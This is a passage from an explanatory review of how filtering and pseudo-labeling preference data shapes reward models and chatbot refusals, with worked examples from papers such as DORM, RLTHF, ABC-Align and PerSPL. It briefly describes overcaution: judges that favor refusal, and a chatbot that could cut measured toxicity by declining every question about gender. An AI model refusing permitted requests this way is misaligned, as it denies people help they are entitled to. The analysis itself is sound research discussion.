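The choice of judge also affects the final results. The researchers trained one chatbot with the doubtful labels reversed and compared it with an ordinarily trained chatbot, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The chatbot trained on reversed labels won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on 100 harmful prompts, but won 20 and lost 20 on 100 ordinary requests. The benefit therefore appeared where people are most likely to disagree about refusals. Some of the reversed labels probably came from annotators who clicked the wrong answer, and others from annotators who thought the chatbot should have complied. If the judge favors refusal, both kinds of reversal will count as improvements.

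### How strict should a filter be?

A stricter filter isn't always better, even when every case has a right answer. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, trained a small model to read attributes such as pattern or color from photographs in an online shop. For each of 5,000 unlabeled listings, the model answered every question seven times, and its most common answer became the pseudo-label. The filter kept a pseudo-label only if the share of answers matching it exceeded a threshold. Training then taught the model to prefer answers that matched the pseudo-label over those that didn't.

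| Threshold | Votes needed out of seven | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 85.7% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 83.1% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 82.5% |

Training raised accuracy from 75.1% at all four thresholds, and an intermediate one helped most. Kulkarni explains this as a balance between the quality and quantity of labels. The training format probably contributed too. Each training example needs one answer that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't, so a question with seven identical answers yields none. At the highest threshold, the model therefore learned only from questions with exactly one answer that differed from the rest. Lower thresholds also admit closer votes, which yield more examples per question (three for a 4–3 vote, one for a 6–1 vote).

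When Kulkarni instead trained the model to reproduce the pseudo-labeled answers directly, with the threshold at 0.5, accuracy fell as the data grew, from 78.5% with 1,000 listings to 66% with 5,000, well below the starting point. The filter was the same in both cases, so passing a threshold doesn't make a pseudo-label safe to train on.

The test set had 7,145 attributes, each with one answer that a person had verified. Judging color or pattern depends little on a person's values. Tastes may differ on another attribute, the occasion a garment suits, but the test accepts only one answer there too.

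*DORM* goes in the opposite direction from a confidence filter, by giving uncertain cases more weight. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, run the reward model several times on the same answer with random parts of the network switched off. The variance of the predictions, u, measures how unsure the model is. A second quantity, q, measures how far the recorded rating lies from the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The starting weight is

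w = exp(u − γq),

where γ sets how heavily disagreement with the label counts. A later stage adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a trusted validation set. With 50,000 examples, the resulting model scored 90.5% on RewardBench, about the same as the 90.4% and 90.2% of two models that had used at least ten times as much data. It did better than either on the harder chat questions, with 83.4% against 76.8% and 76.5%. That is evidence that uncertain cases can be among the most useful ones to learn from, although the three models also differ in size and training data.

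However, the formula can nearly remove a dispute from the first stage when the model has learned that opinion is split. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, γ is 1, and half of the annotators rate an answer 1 while the other half rate it 0. If the model has never seen anything like the answer, its predictions might range evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and every rating gets a weight of about 0.56. If the model has learned that opinion is split, its predictions might lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Then q is 5, and ratings on both sides get a weight of about 0.007. RewardBench couldn't measure this loss, and HelpSteer2, one of the training datasets, had already lost its most disputed samples before release.

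### Five ways to handle disagreement

The experiment closest to the question compares training sets that treat the same human disagreements differently. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, sensitivity and emotional awareness, giving 5,475 ratings for each quality and 27,375 in total. An uncensored chatbot wrote the 1,761 different answers, sometimes under instructions to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each answer had an average of 3.1 raters.

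The raters differed on 85.3% of the answers. That is an upper limit on how many were contested, because any difference on the five-point scale counted. Three people who choose at random between "disagree" and "strongly disagree" will differ 75% of the time, even though none of them thinks the answer is toxic.

Ali and colleagues built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used each to fine-tune seven language models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the original models:

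| Training labels | Approximate number | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 243–273 | −0.039 |

The researchers don't state the size of the unanimous set. The range here follows from the disagreement rate, which was between 84.5% and 86.2% for every quality.

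Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity six times as much as keeping only the unanimous ones, and 53% more than majority voting. They go further than their results support when they conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that consensus filters suppress minority perspectives.

The unanimous set had about a twentieth as many labels as the full one. If each training example needed two surviving answers to the same prompt, and only 15% of answers survived, as few as 2% of the possible examples may have remained. Any training set that small might have had little effect. A random sample of the same size would have shown how much of the shortfall came from the filter rather than the set's size, but the experiment didn't include one.

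Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both give each of the 1,761 answers one label. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting did, and it achieved 95% of the effect of keeping every rating with a third as many labels. But an average preserves almost no information about disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, as do two ratings of 3. If averaging still works nearly as well as keeping every rating, the advantage of keeping them all can't come mainly from showing the model that people disagreed.

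Random error is a simpler explanation. With about three raters and five options, there is often no majority. Two raters who disagree tie, as do three raters who give three different ratings. The researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority" label was frequently one person's rating, which would explain why majority voting barely beat a single rater. Averaging reduces the effect of individual errors. It also lets a minority rating shift the label slightly, which a true majority vote never does, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from dissent.

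Another of their comparisons removed hesitant ratings by converting the five-point scale to a two-way choice and dropping the "neutral" ratings. The reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198. Converting to three points and keeping the neutral ratings gave a reduction of 0.225. Some of the loss therefore came from merging "agree" with "strongly agree", and dropping the neutral ratings may account for the rest.

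All of these comparisons measure toxicity as scored by a language model. Two experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85% of them, so the measurement is reasonable for its purpose. But a chatbot can become less toxic without representing anyone's views better, for example by declining every question about gender. To learn whether the unanimous set lost minority views, the researchers would have had to compare the trained models' judgments with the spread of the human ratings.

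### Telling noise from dissent

All of these filters rely on an assumption about why a label is unusual. Neither one label per pair nor several labels from different people is enough to determine the reason.

Suppose that a share m of the population sincerely prefers answer B and everyone else prefers A. Each annotator also slips with probability e and marks the answer they don't prefer. The share of labels for B is then

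d = m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e.

If d is 30%, there may be no dissenters and a slip rate of 30%, or 30% of the population may dissent and no one slips. It's also possible that 20% dissent and everyone slips one time in six. In all three cases, the next new annotator has a 30% chance of choosing B, so recruiting more people measures the 30% more precisely but can't show which case produced it.

Asking the same person again can. People who made a slip will probably not repeat it, while people with a settled preference will. If slips are independent, the chance that someone gives the same label twice is

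s = 1 − 2e(1 − e),

which depends only on the slip rate. A developer who measures s can work out e, and then m = (d − e) / (1 − 2e). Following the same people across similar pairs, such as two requests that raise the same question about refusing, gives a further clue:

| Cause of the 30% | Label for B from a new person | Same label when asked twice | Same person picks B's side on two similar pairs |
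|---|---|---|---|
| Slips only | 30% | 58% | 9% |
| One fifth dissent, one label in six is a slip | 30% | 72% | 16% |
| Dissent only | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The last column requires only a record of who gave which label, not repeated questions. Public preference datasets often lack this record, even though collecting it takes no extra effort.

Asking annotators the same question twice has weaknesses. People may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which makes a careless mistake look like a firm opinion. A persistent misunderstanding can also be mistaken for dissent, since an annotator who accepts the sieve of Eratosthenes as an answer about generators will accept it again next week. To separate hard cases from contested ones, someone has to supply the missing fact and ask again, or at least ask for a reason.

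Even without repeated ratings, patterns among groups can show that some disagreement is systematic. In the data of Ali and colleagues, men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, a gap that random slips wouldn't explain. The difference carried over into training, where models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. A filter that removed one group's labels more often would therefore slightly change what a model does. But gender explains very little of the overall disagreement. Agreement on toxicity was equally low among women and among men, at 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

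### From human labels to pseudo-labels

Apart from Kulkarni's, these experiments start with human labels and discard some of them. In confidence-filtered self-labeling, no person has judged the pairs that the filter drops. SelectiveRM can delete 30 real dissenting opinions, while a confidence filter on pseudo-labels can only leave out guesses. The human-label experiments may therefore overstate the harm from dropping pairs in self-training. They also don't measure the harm from keeping disputed pairs with one-sided pseudo-labels, since a dropped human label is never replaced with a label for the other side.

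One result partly applies to self-training loops like SSRM's. Zhang, Jing and colleagues also tested a version of CRM in which each reward model selected its own training pairs instead of its partner's. It did worse than the version with two models, which they attribute to confirmation bias, where a model's early mistakes affect what it learns next. SSRM's loop has the same structure because one model chooses and labels its own training pairs. But this experiment also measured accuracy against single labels.

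A direct test would need pairs with many votes each, most of them hidden from the model. It would compare three self-training runs: one that keeps only pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold, one that keeps an equal number chosen at random, and one that uses human labels for the pairs the threshold dropped. The score would be the squared difference between the model's probability that a response is preferred and the share of hidden votes for that response, reported separately for settled and divided pairs. MultiPref is large enough for training, but its four votes per pair are too few to measure a split of opinion for testing.

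## How can uncertain cases be kept without trusting bad labels?

A developer can keep uncertain pairs by having people judge a sample of them, using that sample to correct the pseudo-labels, recording probabilities instead of winners, or filtering separately for each person. All of these methods need human labels for at least some disputed pairs. Good evidence shows that they raise accuracy, but few tests measure whether they preserve disagreement. Statistics also can't determine what a chatbot should do once its developers know that people disagree.

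### Auditing the discarded pairs

The simplest remedy is to draw a random sample of the discarded pairs and have several people judge each one. Every discarded pair then has some chance of getting a human label, which restores overlap. Suppose a filter drops 400,000 pairs and five people judge each of 500 random ones, which takes 2,500 judgments. If 30% of the sample is contested, the share among all discarded pairs is probably between 26% and 34%.

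An audit can start with two judgments per pair, as long as it includes some of the pairs the filter kept. Two random people disagree half the time when opinion is evenly split, but only 9.5% of the time when it is split 95–5 (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If the two judges disagree on 35% of the discarded pairs and 12% of the kept ones, the filter is disproportionately removing pairs that people disagree about. If they disagree on 25% of both, the kept pairs contain as much disagreement as the discarded ones. Two judgments aren't enough to identify which individual pairs are contested, and distinguishing careless errors from firmly held views requires asking the same people again.

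The judges in an audit should be people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, notes that the models tend to agree with one another more than human annotators do. On contested subjects such as hate speech, an audit by language models could therefore miss the disagreement it was meant to find.

Training on the audited labels is harder than counting them. To stand in for all the discarded pairs, each audited pair would need a weight of 800. Its five judgments share that weight, so one careless judgment would count as much as 160 ordinary labels. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025) warn in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* that such weighting tends to make training unstable. Capping the weights helps but leaves the disputed pairs under-represented.

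In Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues use another way to apply human labels to more pairs. They show language models similar pairs that people have already judged, ask the models to label the new pair, and combine the results. This takes less human labeling, but the combined label still marks one response as better, so one annotator's view of a refusal can spread to many similar pairs.

### Choosing which pairs people see

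Random audits use many human labels on pairs that a model could have labeled correctly. To reduce this waste, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has GPT-4o label every pair and trains a reward model on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's label. It keeps the labels that the scores clearly support and, without human review, reverses those that the scores clearly contradict. People label the pairs near the point in the ranking where the reversals stop, and their labels appear several times in the next round's training data.

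With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF dialogues, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With labels for 7% of the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Compared with a label on a random pair, each of these human labels improved accuracy about 16 times as much on the dialogues and five times as much on the summaries.

The dialogue figure looks too high for ordinary human votes. OpenAI reported two agreement rates for its InstructGPT labelers in 2022, and the higher was 77%. If two annotators agree on 77% of pairs, even a perfect model can match one annotator's choices on at most about 87% of them. The labels treated as human in this test are therefore probably more consistent than individual votes, and the test contains less disagreement than a real audit would.

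RLTHF also probably neglects many disputed pairs, which matter most for this question. Xu and colleagues expect GPT-4o's labels to be right only slightly more than half the time in a middle region between the clear agreements and the clear contradictions. They consider human labels inefficient there, and their method can leave part of the region out of training. A pair that evenly splits people would probably fall in this region, because any label would match a randomly chosen person's vote only half the time.

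Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates what a judge doesn't know from what people dispute. The judge, a language model, predicts how a group of people would divide. The method treats this prediction as worth a certain number of human votes and adds any real votes to it. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p).

Here m is the estimated division of opinion, p is the true one and y is the next vote. H is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two answers and 0 when the answer is certain. E[H(p)] is the disagreement expected among people, which more labels can't reduce. I(y; p) is the judge's uncertainty about the true split, measured by how much one more vote would reveal about it.

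Suppose the judge predicts a 50–50 split, and its prediction carries as much weight as five votes. Total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.13 bits is ignorance. After 50 people vote and split 25–25, total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but ignorance has fallen to 0.013 bits. A rule that sends people the cases with the highest total uncertainty would keep sending this one, although more votes would add almost no information. The training data should record the split instead.

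Lail tested the method on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, yet its predicted splits were off by about three times as much as sampling noise would explain. With extra labels for a tenth of the 3,113 cases, choosing cases by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so a developer could get most of the benefit just by counting labels. ChaosNLI covers language rather than values, but the test at least scored the method on how well it recovers a split.

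### Correcting the pseudo-labels

A labeled sample can also show how far the pseudo-labels are off, which allows the developer to subtract the error. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) does this with a small change to the usual loss:

corrected loss = pseudo-loss on all pairs − (pseudo-loss on labeled pairs − true loss on labeled pairs).

Each term is an average. The pseudo-loss treats the model's pick as the right answer, and the true loss uses the human label. The labeled pairs also have model picks, so the bracket estimates how much the pseudo-labels distort the loss.

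Suppose each of 1,000 similar pairs contains a refusal (A) and a helpful reply (B). The model picks A every time, but people who judge 100 random pairs choose A in 55 of them. Ordinary self-training combines these 100 human labels with the model's pseudo-labels for the other 900 pairs, which puts support for A at 95.5%. The corrected estimate takes the model's support for A across all pairs (100%) and subtracts the gap between the model and people on the judged pairs (100% − 55%), which gives 55%.

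Minimizing the loss gives the same result. If the model gives A a probability of p, both pseudo-losses equal −log p and cancel, leaving −0.55 log p − 0.45 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.55. More generally, the paper shows that the true parameters are a local minimum of the corrected loss but not of the ordinary one.

In this example, the pseudo-labels contribute nothing, and 100 votes leave a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Pseudo-labels reduce that margin only if they vary with people's choices. The subtraction can also destabilize a flexible model. On a labeled pair where the person chose B and the model picked A, the corrected loss falls without limit as the probability of A approaches zero. The original method therefore phases in the correction during training.

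The correction is only as good as the labeled sample. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 pairs are settled at 95–5 and 300 are disputed at 55–45, and the model picks A in all of them. If every human label comes from a settled pair, the correction lowers the model's 100% support for A to 95% for every pair. The true average is 83%, and the estimate for the disputed pairs is 40 points too high. Filtering the human labels for consensus causes the same failure, because the correction then pulls the model toward the filtered opinions. The sample has to include disputed pairs, with all of their votes.

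### When the model is wrong only about some topics

A reward model may be good at predicting people's choices about cooking and bad at predicting their choices about refusals. Research on mobile networks shows the effect of applying the same correction to all pseudo-labels when their accuracy varies in this way. In *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning*, Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to aim an antenna at phones in a city. The pseudo-labels were calculated as if no building blocked the signal, so they were exact where the antenna had a clear view and badly wrong elsewhere.

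With 150 labeled positions out of 30,000, the standard correction worked almost perfectly where the view was clear, but behind buildings it did worse than training on the 150 labels alone. The correction is right on average, but with so few labels it is too noisy to cancel large errors. Tuning a single overall weight for the pseudo-labels left them unused everywhere. Tuning one weight for positions with a clear view and another for those behind buildings matched the best method in both zones.

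For preference data, the zones could be topics, with a low weight for pseudo-labels about refusals and a high weight for those about cooking. Someone has to define the topics first, and each topic needs enough human labels to estimate its weight.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning*, adjust for the label itself. People are more willing to tag a photograph of a Chihuahua than one of a leatherback turtle, so the labeled data contain too few turtles. A model trained on them has low confidence in rare classes, and a fixed threshold then discards nearly all of its turtle predictions, even when they are right. Hu and colleagues give labeled examples of rare classes more weight and lower the threshold for those classes:

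threshold for class c = τ₀ · (P(c) / P(most common class))^β.

Here τ₀ is the usual threshold, P(c) is how often the model currently predicts the class, and β controls the strength of the adjustment. With τ₀ = 0.95 and β = 0.5, a class predicted a quarter as often as the most common one needs a probability of only 0.475. A doubly robust loss combines the weights and the thresholds. In a ten-class test with 50 labels for the most common class and one for the rarest, accuracy rose from 65.6% with FixMatch to 93.8%. With balanced labels and 250 examples, the method made little difference.

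Lower thresholds helped because the discarded predictions were mostly correct, but on contested pairs they would just add more one-sided labels. "Answer A won" isn't a natural class, since the order of the answers is arbitrary. A developer would have to define classes such as "the refusal won", which is possible for refusals but hard for most other disputes.

Pham and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how common each class is in the unlabeled data. Their estimator averages the model's probabilities, then adds the errors on the labeled cases, each divided by the chance that such a case has a label. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer a refusal, but the model estimates 80%. Of those who prefer the refusal, 20% label the pair, and of the others, 10% do. The data then contain 120 labels for refusing and 40 against, which is 75% support. The estimator gives

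0.8 + [(120 / 0.2) × (1 − 0.8) + (40 / 0.1) × (0 − 0.8)] / 1,000 = 0.60.

This is correct even though both the model and the raw labels were wrong. In this example, a correct model would not make up for wrong labeling rates, although the term "doubly robust" is meant to imply that it would. If the model correctly predicts 60% but the developer assumes that everyone labels at the average rate of 16%, the estimate is 75%. A correct model can make up for wrong rates when the chance of labeling depends on the text, but not when it depends on the person's choice.

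### Accepting some bias

When human labels are very scarce, an unbiased correction can be so noisy that a slightly biased one does better. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, add a setting a that controls how much of the correction to apply. At a = 1 the bias disappears, and at a = 0 the method trusts the pseudo-labels completely. In between, the remaining bias is (1 − a)B, where B is the bias of the pseudo-labels. With an almost unlimited number of pseudo-labels, the best setting is

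a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of human labels and S is the part of their variance that the pseudo-labels can't explain. The method estimates a during training. It corrects more when the pseudo-labels are badly biased or human labels are plentiful.

In the main reward-model experiment, the researchers hid most of the labels in a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. They used these hidden labels as pseudo-labels, with some reversed at random. With 1% of the labels visible and 20% of the pseudo-labels reversed, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the visible labels alone.

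They also used real reward models as sources of pseudo-labels, with 5% of the labels visible:

| Source of pseudo-labels | Agreement with recorded labels | Visible labels only | No correction | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

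Strangely, the last row shows that adding labels from an untrained scoring layer raised accuracy by 5 points, even though those labels contain no information about preferences. Random labels pull probabilities toward 0.5, so they may have kept the model from overfitting its few real labels. If so, part of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause. Still, ABC-Align came first in every comparison, including tests on chatbots trained directly on preferences and on math problems.

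The setting that works best on average can work poorly for contested cases. Suppose people unanimously choose A on 98% of pairs and split 55–45 for A on the other 2%, while the pseudo-label is always A. With 100 human labels, the formula gives a = 0.48, because the pseudo-labels are nearly right overall. The estimated share choosing A on the disputed pairs is then 79%, though the true share is 55%. If all the pairs were disputed, a would be 0.99 and the estimate 55.5%. A single setting therefore corrects disputes least when they are rare. Separate settings for each topic would help, as they did with the antenna.

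The tests could not have revealed this problem, because each pair had one accepted winner and the errors in the main experiment were randomly reversed labels. In a simulation, ABC-Align's advantage was mostly on pairs with a narrow gap between the answers, where disputes would also occur. But the test checked only whether the model picked the right answer, not whether it assigned close calls a probability near one half.

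### Labels that record a probability

Soft labels address a different fault, the loss of dissent when a pseudo-label records only the winner. With a soft label of 0.55, the model's predicted preference for a pair settles at 55–45 during training, while a hard label pushes it toward 100–0. If the probabilities are accurate, there is no longer any reason to discard near-ties, because their labels record the uncertainty.

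A model learns nothing new from its own soft labels, however. The correction to its scores is proportional to the difference between its predicted probability and the label, so it is zero when the label is the model's current probability. Such labels can keep the model's prediction for a disputed pair from drifting as it learns from other pairs, but they also preserve mistakes. The reward models tested by Zhang and colleagues were no less confident about disputed pairs, so their soft labels would often show a clear preference where people disagree. Better sources are human votes, a judge trained to predict those votes, or the average of several judgments made with different prompts. An even split between people and a shared lack of preference also get the same soft label, so telling them apart requires a distributional reward model.

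In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early use of soft labels in chatbot training, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare two answers according to a written principle. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, the probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%. The researchers then clamped them to between 40% and 60%, so 99% became 60% and 2% became 40%. They found that without clamping, the trained chatbot gave more extreme responses.

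Clamping protects disputed pairs from extreme labels, but it doesn't measure disagreement, so it makes settled pairs look disputed too. With a cap of 0.60, a pair on which 99% of people agree gets a label of 0.60, while a pair split 55–45 keeps its 0.55. If the model wrongly gives the disputed pair 0.99, both pairs end up at 0.60.

### Filtering for each person

The methods so far produce one label or probability for everyone. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind RLTHF) applies the confidence filter separately for each user. Its unlabeled data are single answers to unrelated prompts, and it predicts whether a particular user would like each answer.

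Before it can do that, scores have to mean the same thing across prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and two answers to another score 1 and 0. Both comparisons can be right, but any threshold between 1 and 100 would count both answers to the first prompt as good and both answers to the second as bad. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty on the average score of each labeled pair:

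penalty = ((score of chosen answer + score of rejected answer) / 2)².

The penalty pulls the average toward zero without directly changing the gap. Perfect centering would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

The method then uses the answers each user chose and rejected to fit a curve that converts that user's scores into probabilities. The curve can never fall as the score rises. An answer counts as good for the user if its probability is above a threshold τ, and as bad if it is below 1 − τ. The method leaves out answers in between, but only for that user.

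Suppose τ is 0.8 and one answer has probabilities of 0.92, 0.10 and 0.55 for three users. It becomes a good example for the first user and a bad example for the second, and is dropped from the third user's data. Filtering on the average probability, 0.52, would drop it for all three. Filtering per user can therefore keep disagreements between users, but it still drops the cases that are uncertain for each user.

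The table shows how often each method predicted users' own choices. The first number in each cell is for users whose labels were used in the main training, and the second is for new users who supplied a few labels later.

| Test | Users | One model for everyone | Best other personalized method | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 200, simulated | 88.8 / 89.0 | 94.6 / 94.0 | 95.7 / 95.5 |
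| HelpSteer2 | 100, simulated | 63.0 / 63.2 | 70.7 / 70.9 | 71.6 / 71.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 40, real | 63.2 / 64.3 | 70.0 / 69.8 | 70.7 / 70.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 38, real | 80.3 / 78.1 | 81.3 / 78.4 | 83.0 / 81.0 |

This is a fairer test for dissent than matching a majority, because a model gets credit for correctly predicting an unusual choice. But most of the gain over a single model comes from personalization, not from the pseudo-labels. On HelpSteer2, the personalized model reached 70.9% for the original users without pseudo-labels. Adding pseudo-labels raised accuracy for the original users by 0.5 to 1.8 points across the HelpSteer2 and Reddit settings. Without centering, the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points.

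The main drawback is that every user has to supply labels. The original users in these tests gave between 25 and 100 comparisons each, and new users gave between 9 and 50. If a user's comparisons include no refusals, the method has little basis for predicting how that user views refusals. The model also computes each user's scores by blending a few shared scoring rules, and three of the four tests used only two rules. If a minority's values don't match any blend of those rules, the model will represent them poorly, however many labels its members supply.

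### What should a chatbot do with a dispute?

Even if a reward model correctly records that people split 55–45, the chatbot trained on it may answer as if there were no dispute. Knowing the split does not settle how the chatbot should answer, and if nobody decides, training usually favors the majority. In the standard objective, which Frankel and colleagues set out, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its earlier probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how closely the chatbot stays to its earlier behavior. A 55–45 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20. If both answers were equally likely at first, the majority's answer would appear 55% of the time with β = 1, but 88% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.05.

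Following the majority is reasonable when little is at stake, because more people get what they want and anyone who would have preferred a shorter answer about necklaces can ask for one. Following the majority is harder to defend when the same people are outvoted every time, as with a community whose moral views differ from the majority's on many topics.

Giving several answers helps when the user wants to understand a disagreement, such as whether a war was just, because the user can weigh the reasons on each side. But it takes more space and can make a settled factual question look open. It also fails when the chatbot has to act, because it can't both write the requested text and refuse.

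A clarifying question works best if the user has the missing information. Someone who asks a chatbot to act as a database server can say in a few words whether they want a description or a simulation. Asking adds an exchange, though, which quickly becomes irritating on routine requests. It doesn't help when the dispute is about harm to someone else, since a user who wants to discipline a pet physically can state a preference but can't speak for the animal. A user with bad intentions can also give whichever answer gets the request accepted.

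The case for one consistent rule is strong when requests are dangerous. Suppose 40% of people think a chatbot should answer a certain question about explosives, and the chatbot matches that split by answering 40% of the time. Anyone who asks ten times then has a 99% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.6¹⁰), so the chatbot in effect follows the most permissive view. Personalized rewards have a similar weakness, because a user who wants dangerous help can teach the model that they prefer it. The people who might be hurt usually contribute nothing to the preference data. A fixed rule also treats users alike, and outsiders can test whether the developer keeps to it.

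Such a rule will sometimes refuse harmless requests, and it imposes one group's judgment on everyone else. That is a reason for developers to write the rule down and defend it openly instead of letting it emerge from data cleaning. In WildReward, a few hundred corrected labels were enough to set the refusal policy. Developers who adopt a fixed rule should still keep the record of disagreement, because it shows how many people the rule overrides and for which requests the rule most needs review.
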